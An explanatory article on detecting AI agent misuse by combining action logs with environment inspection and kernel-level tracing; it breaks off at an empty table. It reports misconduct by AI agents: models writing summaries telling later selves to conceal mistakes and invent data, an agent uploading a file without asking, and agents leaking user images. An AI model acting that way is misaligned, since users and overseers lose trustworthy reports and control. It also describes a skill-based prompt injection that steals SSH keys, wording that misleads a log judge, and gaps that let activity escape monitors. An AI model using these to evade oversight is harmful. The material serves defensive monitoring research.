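# Monitoring AI agents with environment state as well as action logs for misuse detection

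## What an agent's log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, running commands or operating applications. The model only produces text, so a program called the harness passes it the user's instruction, then carries out its tool calls and returns the results until the model writes a final message. The harness usually keeps an action log, which contains the instructions, the model's reasoning where the provider releases it, the tool calls, their results and the final message. Many papers call this log a trajectory or a trace.

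To find out whether an agent did harm, people mostly read the agent's log or give it to a log judge, a second language model that decides from the log alone. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) point out in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* that the evidence can also lie in the files, accounts and mailboxes the agent changed. Following a single tool call to its end is the easiest way to see what the log leaves out.

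### One tool call, from instruction to effect

When a user asks an agent to email a slide deck to a named group of colleagues, the harness receives the instruction and writes the first log entry. The settings determine how much that entry records. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export its activity as a stream of events to the operator's own servers. According to Anthropic, the event for a new prompt includes the prompt's length but not its text, unless the operator chooses to include it.

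The harness then sends the instruction to the model, and the model replies with a request for a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, part of an open standard for exporting such records, shows the form: asked about the weather in Paris, the model returns a structured message with an identifier, the tool name "get_weather" and the argument "Paris". For the email, the arguments would be the group's address, a subject line and the attachment. Nothing has happened in the world yet. (The section of the standard that defines these records, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still has the status "Development", so a monitor should not assume that two harnesses log the same fields.)

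The harness checks whether it may run the tool, then runs it. Claude Code writes one event for the permission decision and another when the tool finishes. The second event contains the call's identifier, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of the input and output in bytes. It includes the command or arguments only if the operator turns on another setting. By default, the exported events therefore show that a tool ran, but very little about what it did.

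The mail tool must request that the operating system open the deck's file and connect to the mail server. The harness does not record these requests, known as system calls, but an auditing program on the machine can record each of them if the operator has installed one. The programs that an agent starts also do not automatically report back to the harness. Claude Code does not pass its export settings to the programs it launches, so a script's activity appears in the exported telemetry only if the script's author built in telemetry and somebody configured it.

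The last system to handle the message is the application, Microsoft's mail server Exchange, which writes its own log. Microsoft's *Message tracking* describes the events in this log. Exchange adds a line when it receives the message, a line marked EXPAND when it replaces a group with its members, and more lines when it sends the message on or delivers it to a local mailbox. The lines contain the recipients' addresses and, by default, the subject, but no message content. The effect of delivery is that people have copies of the deck in their inboxes.

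The action log covers the part of this path that runs through the harness. The entries from the auditing program and the mail server are effect telemetry, which consists of records made outside the harness of events such as system calls, network connections or deliveries as they happen. The group's membership list and the contents of the inboxes are part of the environment state, which is the condition at a given moment of the files, devices, accounts, databases and services that the agent can affect.

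### Events and states

Effect telemetry consists of events, which are a different kind of evidence from states. "A program opened this file at 10:02" describes an event. "This file differs from this morning's version" compares two states, which requires a baseline, a record of the environment before the agent acted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, similarly distinguishes occurrences, which have an actor and a time interval, from artifacts, which have content that can be compared with other content.

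The difference between event records and state matters most when an agent reads data. Reading a file of passwords causes an event but usually leaves the file unchanged. If the agent then sends the passwords to an outside server, the only changed state may be on that server, where the victim cannot look, so even a thorough inspection of the victim's own files would find nothing wrong. State can be better evidence of deletions and silent edits. A record deleted from a database stays missing whichever command removed it, while event records expire. Exchange, for example, by default deletes its oldest tracking files once they reach a maximum age or the folder reaches a maximum size.

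Environment state cannot replace the action log, because some harms leave the environment unchanged. An agent may try to follow a malicious instruction and fail, or give a harmful answer without changing any files. Setia and colleagues found such cases among the harms that only their log judge caught, and they note that an outcome verifier cannot detect refusals, attempts or intent.

### What happens inside one entry

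An action log's smallest unit is one tool call, so the log has no separate entries for what that call causes inside a program or a remote service.

In Setia and colleagues' illustrative email example, the agent sends the right deck to the right group, exactly as its user asked. The group includes someone from outside the organisation, but the log contains only the group's name, so a log judge sees a routine internal email and reports no harm. A state verifier, a language model with read-only tools that inspects the environment without seeing the action log, can query the membership list and find the external address.

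The mail server's log would also reveal the outsider. On Microsoft's support forum, Taylor (2024) asked how to track which groups users had written to, because the groups were missing from the results. The accepted answer explained that the server expands a group into its members before sending and logs each individual address. The log can differ from the membership list, because it shows who was in the group when the message went out, while the list shows who is in the group at the moment of the query. If an administrator removes the outsider an hour later, only the log will show that the outsider was sent the deck. Neither source shows whether sending it was wrong. The outsider may be a contractor who is entitled to the deck, and a monitor would need the organisation's rules or somebody to ask to find that out.

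An action log leaves out more when the agent runs a script. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) works through an attack on a citation-checking skill, a folder of instructions and helper scripts that an agent loads for that type of task. The attacker adds one line to the instructions, telling the agent to refresh a cache with a script before reporting. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other machines, to an outside server, and then runs the expected citation check. The action log has a single entry for this, which records that the agent ran the script and that the script exited without an error. The system calls show the upload program opening the key file and then connecting to the attacker's server. The log leaves out details of harmless work too. In one of the paper's ordinary runs, a snippet of code recorded as one log entry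 connected to a bibliographic service 35 times to look up seven titles.

A reader of the log can sometimes reconstruct what a script did. If the agent wrote the script, its text is in the log as the argument of an earlier call, unless the harness cut it short (Claude Code's exported events truncate argument values of more than 512 characters). If the script came with a skill or a download, the log may contain only its name. Even an accurate copy of the request does not reliably show its effects, because agents turn the same request into a different set of system actions on each run (*AgentLoupe*, 2026).

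System calls, by contrast, can show that a connection was made but not why. The citation checker must contact outside servers to do its job, so a connection to an unfamiliar host does not prove theft. *AgentSight* (2025) describes existing tools as limited in one of two ways: those that trace the application miss what happens in other processes, and those that trace system calls lack the context to tell a benign task from a malicious one.

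### What the agent writes about itself

The other weakness of the action log is that the agent being judged writes part of it. The model writes the reasoning, the explanations between calls and the final message, and the harness only stores them. In most designs, though, the harness writes the entries for tool calls, and the model cannot leave out a call that the harness carried out. Bühler and colleagues describe the log as what the agent reports about itself, which overstates the agent's part in these designs.

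Wang and colleagues grade records by origin. A record may come from the running software, from a model or person who judged the run afterwards, or from the agent's own statement. They treat the agent's statements, including its written reasoning, as the weakest kind of record. Written reasoning, they argue, is model output, not an observation of the computation that produced the action; a model may cite a passage it never used, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

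When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to such summaries during training, telling their later selves to conceal mistakes from the user. Some told them to invent missing historical data and not to disclose it. A monitor that trusted the later messages to the user would have been misled. But the instructions were written plainly in the summaries, so the model's text is worth reading as evidence, even if it can't be relied on as an account of what happened.

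Setia and colleagues tested whether an agent's description of its own actions can fool a judge that reads its log. They kept the agent's command and its result identical and varied only the wording around them. The judge caught the harm in 3 of 6 runs when the task made a minimal request for a closing report, and in 4 of 6 when the task also asked the agent to confirm its compliance, so more narration by the agent made no visible difference. The judge caught the harm in only 1 of 6 runs when the task opened with a preamble declaring the work authorised. Six runs per condition are too few for either difference to be statistically significant. If the drop is real, though, an attacker who writes the prompt might be able to mislead the judge without the agent lying.

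### Who is behind the harm

Harm through an agent can come from deliberate misuse, planted instructions or overreach. In deliberate misuse, the user instructs the agent to cause harm. Planted instructions come from a third party, who hides them in a web page, an email or a skill that the agent will read. The key-stealing script above is an example, and its victim is the user. In overreach, the agent exceeds its task or authority without anyone asking for the harm. Only the first two are strictly misuse, but a monitor also has to watch for overreach because the traces may not be enough to distinguish it from misuse.

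Malicious and non-malicious uploads can leave similar traces. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a user asked a model for the names of all lakes above a certain size. The agent found the answer with a local program, but its instructions called for a citation from the browser, so it uploaded its file to the internet, without asking the user, to have something to cite. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was one of six incidents OpenAI released in September 2026, the first under a new disclosure framework. At the level of system calls, a program opened a local file and sent it to an outside host. The theft of the SSH keys produces the same pattern, as would an employee telling an agent to smuggle out a customer list.

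Each cause needs a different remedy. For a malicious user, the operator would block the account and perhaps call a lawyer. For a planted instruction, the operator has to remove the poisoned skill, look for other runs that loaded it and replace the stolen credentials; suspending the user would not help. Overreach calls for changing the agent's permissions or the model, and for cleaning up. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* distinguishes the leak from a theft by an outside hacker, because OpenAI's own agents had moved the images while carrying out tasks. OpenAI worked with the hosting sites to take the images down. In its wider investigation, it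 notified dozens of outside organisations and began reviewing its internal logs, which it expects could take months.

An investigator needs to know where a harmful instruction came from to choose the remedy, and the action log is the main place to look. The instruction may appear in the user's message or in the text of a web page that a tool returned, or it may not appear at all. This test is imperfect because a user can plant an instruction in a document and then send the agent an innocent-looking request to read it.

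### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor can miss harm or raise a false alarm. The counts below come from Setia and colleagues, who ran a log judge on 150 recorded runs from OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. The judge saw the log and a caption of the final screen. Human annotators had marked 61 of the runs as harmful.

| | Judge reported harm | Judge reported no harm | Total |
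|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 41 | 20 | 61 |
| Harmless runs | 6 | 83 | 89 |
| Total | 47 | 103 | 150 |

Recall, the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, is 67% (41 of 61). The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that it flags, is 7% (6 of 89). Precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful, is 87% (41 of 47).

Precision depends on how common harm is, and about two in five runs in this benchmark are harmful. If only one run in a thousand were harmful in ordinary use, a judge with the same recall and false-alarm rate would raise about a hundred false alarms for every harmful run it caught, and its precision would drop to about 1%. All three figures also depend on the labels. OS-Harm's annotators worked from the action log, so they could have labeled a run harmless when its harm was visible only in the environment, as with the email to the group that included an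 outsider.

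## Deciding whether to observe the environment as well

The email group that included an outsider and the citation checker that stole keys show how a log judge can miss harm, but not how often it does or how much harm a state verifier would miss. Setia and colleagues measured both by having the same model judge the same runs from different evidence. Earlier work changed the evidence and the type of checker at the same time, so either change could have explained the results.

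### How the comparison worked

All the judges used the same definition of harm and the same reasoning effort setting. The log judge received the task's instruction, every tool call and the agent's final message, and gave its verdict in a single reply. The test software removed the log before the state verifier started, so keeping the log from the verifier did not depend on the model obeying an instruction to ignore it. Setia and colleagues also tested a combined judge, a single model with both the log and the inspection tools.

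A state verifier has to decide which parts of the environment to inspect. On OS-Harm, the software blocked all inspection tools until the verifier had written a plan listing the violations worth checking. The verifier then recorded whether the evidence confirmed each suspicion, ruled it out or left it undecided. If it never saw the evidence it needed, the run counted as having no verdict rather than a verdict of no harm.

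Two of the three test environments come from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a platform for attacking agents in simulation. It has replicas of more than 50 services, with tasks in which the user or a third party tries to get the agent to do harm. Each attack comes with a deterministic rule, written in advance, that checks one fact about the environment. Setia and colleagues used an environment where the agent has a Linux shell and another where it operates a browser with saved passwords and payment cards. They rewrote some tasks so that the agent caused the same harm by a different route, for instance by copying a stolen file to another folder or encoding its contents. A separate program, with access that the judges lacked, then determined whether the harm had happened. This left 45 usable shell runs, 44 of them harmful, and 75 browser runs, 22 of them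 harmful.

OS-Harm supplied the other 150 runs, all recordings of OpenAI's o4-mini operating a desktop computer. They cover deliberate misuse, planted instructions and misbehaviour by the model itself, with 50 runs each. Human annotators marked 41 of the misuse runs, 12 of the planted-instruction runs and 8 of the misbehaviour runs as harmful. OS-Harm's broad definition of harm includes starting on a harmful request without finishing it and abandoning the user's task to follow an instruction in a document. The state verifier could not query the original machines, so it inspected recordings of each screen and the files that were on the machine before the agent started.

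Setia and colleagues used versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge models in all three environments and repeated half of OS-Harm with GPT-4.1. The figures below are for DeepSeek unless otherwise stated.

### What each judge caught

| | Shell | Browser | OS-Harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 44 | 22 | 61 | 127 |
| Caught by both judges | 28 | 5 | 33 | 66 |
| Caught by the state verifier alone | 11 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
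| Caught by the log judge alone | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Caught by neither | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| Recall of the log judge | 68% | 23% | 67% | 60% |
| Recall of the state verifier | 89% | 95% | 64% | 78% |
| Recall of the two together | 93% | 95% | 77% | 86% |

The state verifier found 33 harmful runs that the log judge missed, about a quarter of the total, and the log judge found 10 that the state verifier missed. These totals depend on how many runs each environment contributed, so the columns for each environment are more informative. In the browser, the log judge was nearly useless and added nothing to the state verifier. On OS-Harm, the two performed about equally well, and using both raised recall by ten percentage points over the log judge alone.

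Part of this contrast comes from how the runs were labelled. In the shell and browser environments, a program decided whether a run was harmful by inspecting the environment, so it could not count a harm that left the environment unchanged. OS-Harm's labels were made from the log, so they could miss harms visible only in the environment. Each judge did relatively better where the labels came from the same kind of evidence it used. The state verifier's true advantage probably lies between the browser's 72 points and OS-Harm's minus 3, and it will vary with what the agent does.

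OS-Harm's log judge also received the caption of the final screen. A judge given only the log might have caught less, so the comparison may understate how much observing the environment adds.

Only OS-Harm has enough harmless runs with verdicts to be informative about false alarms. Both judges reached a verdict on 86 of its 89 harmless runs; the state verifier ran out of budget on the other three. The log judge raised 6 false alarms and the state verifier raised 14. Some of those 14 may have been real harms that the annotators could not see in the log, but nobody has rechecked them against the recordings.

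In the browser, neither judge raised a false alarm, but this was partly because the state verifier gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs. In 18 of those, the software stopped it for repeating the same query five times. The verifier reached a verdict on all 22 harmful runs within its limits, which suggests that finding a changed payment card is easier than confirming that nothing has changed. An operator would need a plan for runs where the verifier reaches no verdict.

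### Harms that the log judge missed

Changing where stolen data ended up was enough to mislead the log judge. It gave the right verdict on four of the eight shell tasks that altered only the destination folder, while the state verifier was right on all eight. The log contained the full copy command in these runs, so the judge had the evidence but classified it as harmless. Its written reasons suggest why. For 27 of the 31 harms it missed across the shell and browser environments, it cited some form of authorisation, instruction or routine. It described the action as following instructions in 16 of its misses, but in only one of the 35 cases where it correctly reported harm. These figures come from a keyword search, and Setia and colleagues had not checked by hand whether the phrases drove the verdicts.

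The tasks themselves encouraged this reading. Every variant of a task used the same jailbreak framing, a text meant to keep the agent from refusing, and the log judge read that text too. In the experiment that varied only the wording of the record, the log judge's verdict shifted with the wording and the state verifier's did not. This fits the explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. A log judge might do better on ordinary logs, but malicious users can also write jailbreaks, so the lower figure is still relevant to misuse.

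A person can usually work out what a shell command does from its text, but a click in a browser reveals little about what it changed. In one browser task, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The log shows that the agent wrote a card, but only the stored data shows that the user's card is gone. Twelve of the browser harms damaged saved data in this way. The log judge missed all twelve, and the state verifier missed one.

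Studies of whether agents complete their tasks also support observing the environment. *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents in simulated desktop programs, compares automated graders with human verdicts on 120 tasks. Fixed checks on the application's state agreed with people on 113 tasks, while a language model working from the agent's reasoning and actions agreed on 95. Mistakes in such programs can be hard to see on a screen, as when an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones.

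*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge whether an agent had succeeded, giving the same model either the log alone or the log plus tools for inspecting the environment. The tools raised F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, by about 13 points for both models tested. GPT-5-mini gained 18 to 31 points on office programs, but only 7 on file tasks and 2 on databases. DeepSeek V3.2 gained most on presentations, but its gains on documents and spreadsheets were no larger than on files. Judging task completion differs from detecting harm, because a grader knows what a finished task should look like. But the effect of a click is just as hard to infer from a log in both cases, so an operator has more reason to inspect the environment if its agents work through graphical interfaces than if they type commands.

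### Evidence that the log judge misread

If the log judge missed the theft even though the log contained the copy command, a better reading of the log might catch some of the missed cases with fewer resources than observing the environment. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Claw-Eval* with a benchmark that keeps the action log, the records of the services the agent called and a snapshot of the final environment. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full log and the source code of the benchmark's grading rules. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the benchmark's grader had found. Two reviewers who did not know which grader had flagged which case examined those 12 and, in their final decision, judged all of them to be violations.

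Ye and colleagues then added the service records to the judge's input. The judge still missed the same 12 violations and raised two more false alarms. The improvement came from running the rules as code. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, and the contact list has three people named Zhang. The rule forbids messaging any of them without first asking which one is meant. A program can apply that rule consistently to every tool call, while the language model sometimes produced justifications for the agent's behaviour.

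These results show that giving more records to the same judge may achieve nothing. They do not show that extra evidence is useless, because the judge was a small, fast model making a single pass, and the 27 violations include only those that somebody had written a rule for. The choice of model also matters. In the results from Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 from the log alone, while GPT-5-mini scored 72 with tools.

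Before building a state verifier, an operator can try a stronger log judge and fixed checks on the arguments of tool calls. Neither will help with facts missing from the log, such as who belongs to an email group.

### Harms that the state verifier missed

Eight of the ten harms that only the log judge caught came from OS-Harm, and in those the agent complied with an instruction without changing anything. Three involved planted instructions and the others were misuse or misbehaviour. The log judge caught all twelve harmful runs with planted instructions, and the state verifier caught nine.

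Inspecting the environment alone is also not enough to grade ordinary work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses 2,586 human judgements of a personal assistant's runs, and 411 of them concern how the assistant worked, such as whether it consulted a required source. Many of the actions being judged leave no record in the final state.

On another task, the agent installed a program to record keystrokes, and the state verifier missed it because it checked the environment before the program had taken effect. A later inspection would have helped in this case, but harm can always occur after an inspection.

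Deletions are hard to detect without a record of the environment's earlier state. In one shell task, the agent erased some documents, and the state verifier could not tell whether they had been deleted or had never existed. It had neither the pre-attack record available to the program that established the ground truth nor the log, which contained the deletion command. The log judge also missed the deletion and the keystroke recorder, so both are among the 18 harms that neither it nor the state verifier caught. The combined judge caught both.

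A missing baseline can also lead to wrong labels. One of the two shell harms that only the log judge was credited with catching was an attack on the hosts file, which tells a computer where to find named websites. All the judges with access to the environment reported that the malicious entries were there before the agent started, and the labelling program's notes also record this. Setia and colleagues kept the run in their counts but say that the label looks wrong. If it is, the state verifier was right, and the log judge blamed the agent for entries that were part of the test setup.

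### Turning two verdicts into an alert

An operator with two verdicts on each run can raise an alert when either the log judge or the state verifier reports harm (the either-channel rule), or only when both do (the both-channels rule). The table shows the results of each rule on the 147 OS-Harm runs on which both judges reached a verdict, with the combined judge for comparison. The mistakes column counts both missed harms and false alarms.

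| | Harmful runs flagged (of 61) | Harmless runs flagged (of 86) | Precision | Mistakes (of 147) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log judge alone | 41 (67%) | 6 (7%) | 87% | 26 |
| State verifier alone | 39 (64%) | 14 (16%) | 74% | 36 |
| Either-channel rule | 47 (77%) | 15 (17%) | 76% | 29 |
| Both-channels rule | 33 (54%) | 5 (6%) | 87% | 33 |
| Combined judge | 42 (69%) | 14 (16%) | 75% | 33 |

The either-channel rule catches the most harm. Setia and colleagues note that OS-Sentinel and SABER, two systems with different kinds of checkers, combine their evidence in the same way. Compared with the log judge alone, the rule catches six more harmful runs but raises nine more false alarms, so it makes three more mistakes overall. On these runs, it is the better choice only if missing a harmful run is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold rises when harmful runs are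 rarer than in the benchmark.

The either-channel rule looks much better in the shell and browser environments, where it caught 27 extra harms and raised no false alarms. But only 28 harmless runs there received a verdict from both judges, so the true false-alarm rate could still be around one in ten.

The two judges also miss the same harmful runs more often than they would if their errors were independent. On OS-Harm, the log judge missed 33% of the harmful runs and the state verifier missed 36%. An operator who multiplied these rates would expect about 12% of the harmful runs, or seven, to escape both judges, but 14 escaped both. Setia and colleagues say that the two judges fail on different runs, and despite the overlap, this is true of enough runs to make a second judge useful.

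These figures give little reason to use the both-channels rule. It avoids one of the log judge's six false alarms but misses eight harms that the log judge caught. The other five false alarms remain because the state verifier flagged those runs too. Both judges are the same model with the same definition of harm, so they may make the same errors. The annotators may also have missed real harm in some of those five runs.

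Another option is to accept the verdict when both judges agree and send disagreements to a person. The judges agreed on 123 of the 147 runs, and 15% of those shared verdicts were wrong, compared with 20% when the either-channel rule decided every run. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the 15% excludes the hardest runs. The 24 disagreements contained 14 harmful runs and 10 harmless ones. If a reviewer got all of them right, the operator would catch the same 47 harmful runs as under the either-channel rule, with 5 false alarms instead of 15, but a person would have to review about one run in six. The reviewer would still not see the 14 harmful runs among the 85 that both judges had cleared.

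Setia and colleagues excluded runs that lacked one or both verdicts from these comparisons, but a working monitor has to handle them. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, treats a run as unresolved if evidence collection fails, unless other evidence has already established harm. The same convention suits the either-channel rule. When the state verifier reaches no conclusion, an alert from the log judge still stands, but if the log judge found no harm, the operator should not record the run as clean.

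*V³AST-Bench* also still counts a run as harmful if the agent later refuses the task or restores what it changed. This matters because Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. A monitor that gave too much weight to the refusal would clear a run in which the damage was already done.

### One judge with both kinds of evidence

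Giving a single model both the log and the inspection tools seems simpler than running two judges and combining their verdicts. An ideal detector would do at least as well with more information, because it could ignore the addition, but language models are not ideal detectors. On the 150 OS-Harm runs, the combined judge made far fewer tool calls than the state verifier, averaging 12.6 per run against 24.1. Counting only the calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5. Both had the same budget, and a gap this large and consistent is very unlikely to be chance.

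Setia and colleagues conclude that a model stops investigating once it has an account of what happened. This seems to have caused a miss in one browser run, where the state verifier found the harm but the combined judge, which also had the log, reported none. However, the combined judge made fewer calls partly because the log gave it information more directly. On OS-Harm, it could retrieve the agent's reasoning, its code and the text on the screen for one step in a single call, while the state verifier had to use extra calls to reconstruct the agent's actions by comparing screens.

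The paper's abstract goes further and states that the combined judge misses more harm than the state verifier, but the paper's counts show this only in the browser, where the combined judge missed 2 harms and the state verifier missed 1. In the shell environment, the combined judge missed 3 and gave no verdict on a fourth, while the state verifier missed 5. On OS-Harm, the combined judge missed 19 and the state verifier missed 22. If the run without a verdict counts as a miss, recall was 91% for the combined judge and 89% for the state verifier in the shell environment, 91% and 95% in the browser, and 69% and 64% on OS-Harm.

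Of all 127 harms, the combined judge caught ten that the state verifier missed and missed seven that the state verifier caught. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4.1, on the OS-Harm runs that every judge completed, the combined judge caught 23 of 30 harms and the state verifier caught 18. These results show no sign that adding the log makes a state verifier worse overall.

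The case for two separate judges is that the either-channel rule caught 109 of the 127 harms, while the combined judge caught 102. Five of the seven additional catches came from OS-Harm, with one more false alarm. With GPT-4.1, the published counts imply that the either-channel rule caught 25 of 30 harms with 8 false alarms, and the combined judge caught 23 with 6. These advantages are modest, and running two judges costs more. The state verifier alone costs about 1.7 times as much per run as the combined judge, and the log judge adds another call.

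Separate verdicts are also useful regardless of these margins, because when the judges disagree, the operator learns which kind of evidence led to the flag and has a reason to send the run to a reviewer. A combined judge gives only one answer, which hides such disagreements. But it was the only judge to catch the keystroke recorder and the deleted documents, perhaps because it could use the log to decide what to look for.

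The number of tool calls is still worth watching. Shi and colleagues found that their judges, which also had both kinds of evidence, became more accurate when they were allowed more interactions with the environment, and that the gains were largest when the limit was low. Asking the model to reason for longer did not reliably help. A designer could make a combined judge inspect the environment and record a provisional verdict before it opens the log. This might preserve both the thorough search and the context, but Setia and colleagues did not test it.

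### How stable the figures are

The samples are small enough that the choice of runs affects the scores as much as the choice of judge. When Setia and colleagues split OS-Harm into two halves, the same log judge had an F1 of 65 on one half and 86 on the other, a larger gap than most of those between judges.

The model behind the judge also matters. On the same six harmful runs with planted instructions, the state verifier caught five with DeepSeek and one with GPT-4.1. The log judge performed similarly on them with either model. State verification is harder for a model than reading a log because the model has to plan the search as well as interpret what it finds, so an operator should not assume that a result will carry over to a different model.

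Each judge also ruled only once on each run. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and it is unknown how many verdicts would change on a second attempt. Several of the comparisons above are decided by one or two runs, so a few changed verdicts could reverse them. The browser result is less likely to be reversed, because the state verifier caught 16 harms that the log judge missed, while the log judge caught none that the state verifier missed.

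That result still comes from harms that researchers built for a test. The runs in each environment came from only one agent model, and the researchers chose the tasks partly to see whether changing the route would defeat the fixed checks. Real users and attackers will produce a different mix of harms. OS-Harm's small gain is a better guide if most misuse of an agent is requests for harmful text, while the browser's large gain is a better guide if the agent's users worry about altered payment details.

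### Cost, and a trial on one's own runs

A state verifier is slow and fairly expensive for something that might run after every task. On OS-Harm, it took about two and a half minutes per run and cost 3.6 cents with DeepSeek, or 51 cents with GPT-4.1. At 10,000 runs a day, an operator would pay roughly $360 or $5,100 daily, not including the cost of reviewing alerts.

Setia and colleagues suggest running the state verifier once over a broad set of tasks to discover how agents cause harm, then writing fixed checks for what it finds. They do not recommend it as a live monitor. The original fixed checks caught only 8 of the 44 shell harms, but the researchers had deliberately designed most of the tasks to take routes that the checks did not anticipate, so this figure does not measure how the checks would do in ordinary use. A state verifier could still add to a set of checks. On 32 harmful runs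 with altered routes, it found 28 harms and the original checks found none.

An operator can run the same kind of trial on its own agents. The trial needs a sample of runs whose environments can still be inspected, verdicts from both judges, and people who look at both the log and the environment before labelling each run. Labelling from only one source would introduce the same bias that makes the published results hard to compare. Judging each run several times would show how often the verdicts change. If the state verifier's extra catches are mostly of one kind, such as altered payment details, a fixed check may catch them at a fraction of the cost. If they are varied, or if nobody can describe the harm in advance, the operator has a stronger case for paying for the verifier, at least on the runs where a missed harm would do the most damage.

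## Recording system calls and network traffic

A fixed check can only test recorded facts. When an agent runs commands, the operating system can record its activity in detail from outside the harness, because every program the agent starts must go through the operating system to open a file or reach another machine.

Programs make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and Linux has a built-in audit subsystem that records them. SUSE's *Understanding Linux Audit* explains that one part of the subsystem intercepts the calls inside the kernel, and a background program called auditd writes the records to disk. The subsystem does not block anything.

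The main alternative is an eBPF program, which an administrator loads into the kernel and which the kernel runs each time a chosen type of event occurs. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) states that the kernel first checks the program and rejects it unless it can establish, among other things, that the program accesses memory safely and cannot run indefinitely. Falco, an open-source security monitor, collects system calls through an eBPF program or a kernel module and compares them with rules. A network monitor such as Zeek instead reads network traffic and writes a log entry for each connection.

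Bühler and colleagues use all three tools in AgentSpy, their system for observing agents. Auditd and Zeek supply the data for comparing repeated runs of a task, while Falco alone supplies the data for detecting attacks.

### Where the sensor runs

The simplest place for a sensor is the machine where the agent works. Programs in a container share the host's kernel, so a sensor on the host can record their system calls. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles the calls made inside it, so a sensor on the host mostly records the virtual machine's disk and network activity. An operator who moves agents from containers to virtual machines for better isolation therefore needs to put a sensor inside each virtual machine to keep recording system calls.

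To record system calls and network traffic, AgentSpy starts every run in a new Firecracker microVM, a lightweight virtual machine, from the same saved file system. Software inside the microVM installs what the task needs, starts the sensors, runs the agent, and stops the sensors before gathering the results, so the record excludes installation and clean-up. Software on the host then copies the records out.

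An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel can tamper with sensors running inside the machine. Bühler and colleagues assume that this does not happen. In their threat model, the attacker controls the skill, while the operating system and the agent's own software are benign. A network monitor can run on the host instead, because the virtual machine's traffic has to pass through the host. The agent would find it harder to tamper with the monitor there, but the monitor cannot identify which program in the virtual machine opened a connection.

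### Which calls to keep

Programs constantly make system calls to manage memory or check the time, and recording them all would produce a very large log. For its comparison of runs, AgentSpy leaves out frequent calls whose entries would not name a file, a host or a program. Most of these calls act on an open file, and the log already has an entry for opening it. As a result, the log shows that a program opened a file for writing, but not what or how much it wrote.

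Cui and colleagues record reads and writes only if they completed and moved some data. This suits their aim of tracing where data went, since a refused request transfers nothing. For misuse detection, refused requests are also worth keeping, because an attempt to open somebody's private key is a warning sign even if it fails. AgentSpy's log entries include each call's result, so an investigator can tell refused calls from completed ones.

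Falco monitors the system calls that its installed rules need, plus a few that it needs to function, according to its troubleshooting guide. On a busy machine it can fall behind and drop events, so the guide recommends monitoring fewer calls and simplifying the rules. Recording more calls also slows the agent. *Ellipsis* (2022), a study of auditing on real-time systems, found that Linux's audit subsystem added up to almost 100 microseconds to each recorded call, and a microsecond or less to each call that the rules excluded. At 100 microseconds each, 10,000 recorded calls would add one second to a run.

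Some file activity bypasses the usual system calls. With io_uring, a newer Linux interface, a program can place its requests in a queue instead of making a separate system call for each. A program can also map a file into its memory and change it there. Cui and colleagues' monitor misses both kinds of activity. The manual for Linux's audit rules, *audit.rules(7)*, has a separate section on rules for io_uring, so rules for ordinary system calls may not cover it.

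### How to follow child processes

A running program is a process, and the processes it starts are its children. When an agent runs a script, the script may start an upload program, which may start another program. These processes form a process tree with the agent at its root, and the sensor has to track the whole tree to separate the agent's activity from everything else on the machine.

On Linux, a process usually starts another program by making a copy of itself, which then loads the new program. Cui and colleagues' monitor marks the agent's process and every copy, and the mark remains when a copy loads a new program. This guards against a simple evasion, in which a script starts a background process and exits immediately. Linux assigns the orphaned process to a new parent, so a monitor that later looked up its parent would find no connection to the agent, but the process would still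 have its mark.

A simpler method is to run the agent under its own user account and record everything that account does. AgentSpy's audit rules select events by both user account and process tree. Neither method follows work that the agent hands to a program that was already running. In an attack described in *AgentLoupe*, the agent adds an hourly job to the system's scheduler, and an hour later the scheduler starts a program that gives the attacker remote control. The scheduler is not a child process of the agent, and it may run the job under another account. AgentSpy also shuts down the virtual machine when the task ends, so it would not record the job. Its best chance of detecting the attack is when the agent edits the schedule.

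Cui and colleagues handle some of these cases by marking files as well as processes. When a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark, and so does any process that reads the file. They tested this with a task in which the agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated script then read. The monitor reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs. A trace from Langfuse, which records what instrumented agent software reports, contained none of the unrelated script's activity. The test shows that the mechanism works, but it can't establish how often the mechanism would help, because it used a single chain of events that the researchers had designed.

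### What encrypted traffic still reveals

A system call that opens a connection contains a numerical address, from which an investigator can rarely identify who is at the other end. A network monitor can often supply the name. Most web traffic is encrypted with the TLS protocol, but an observer on the network can still read some information, as the sample connections in Zeek's *ssl.log* show.

| | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | TLS 1.3 with encrypted server name |
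|---|---|---|---|
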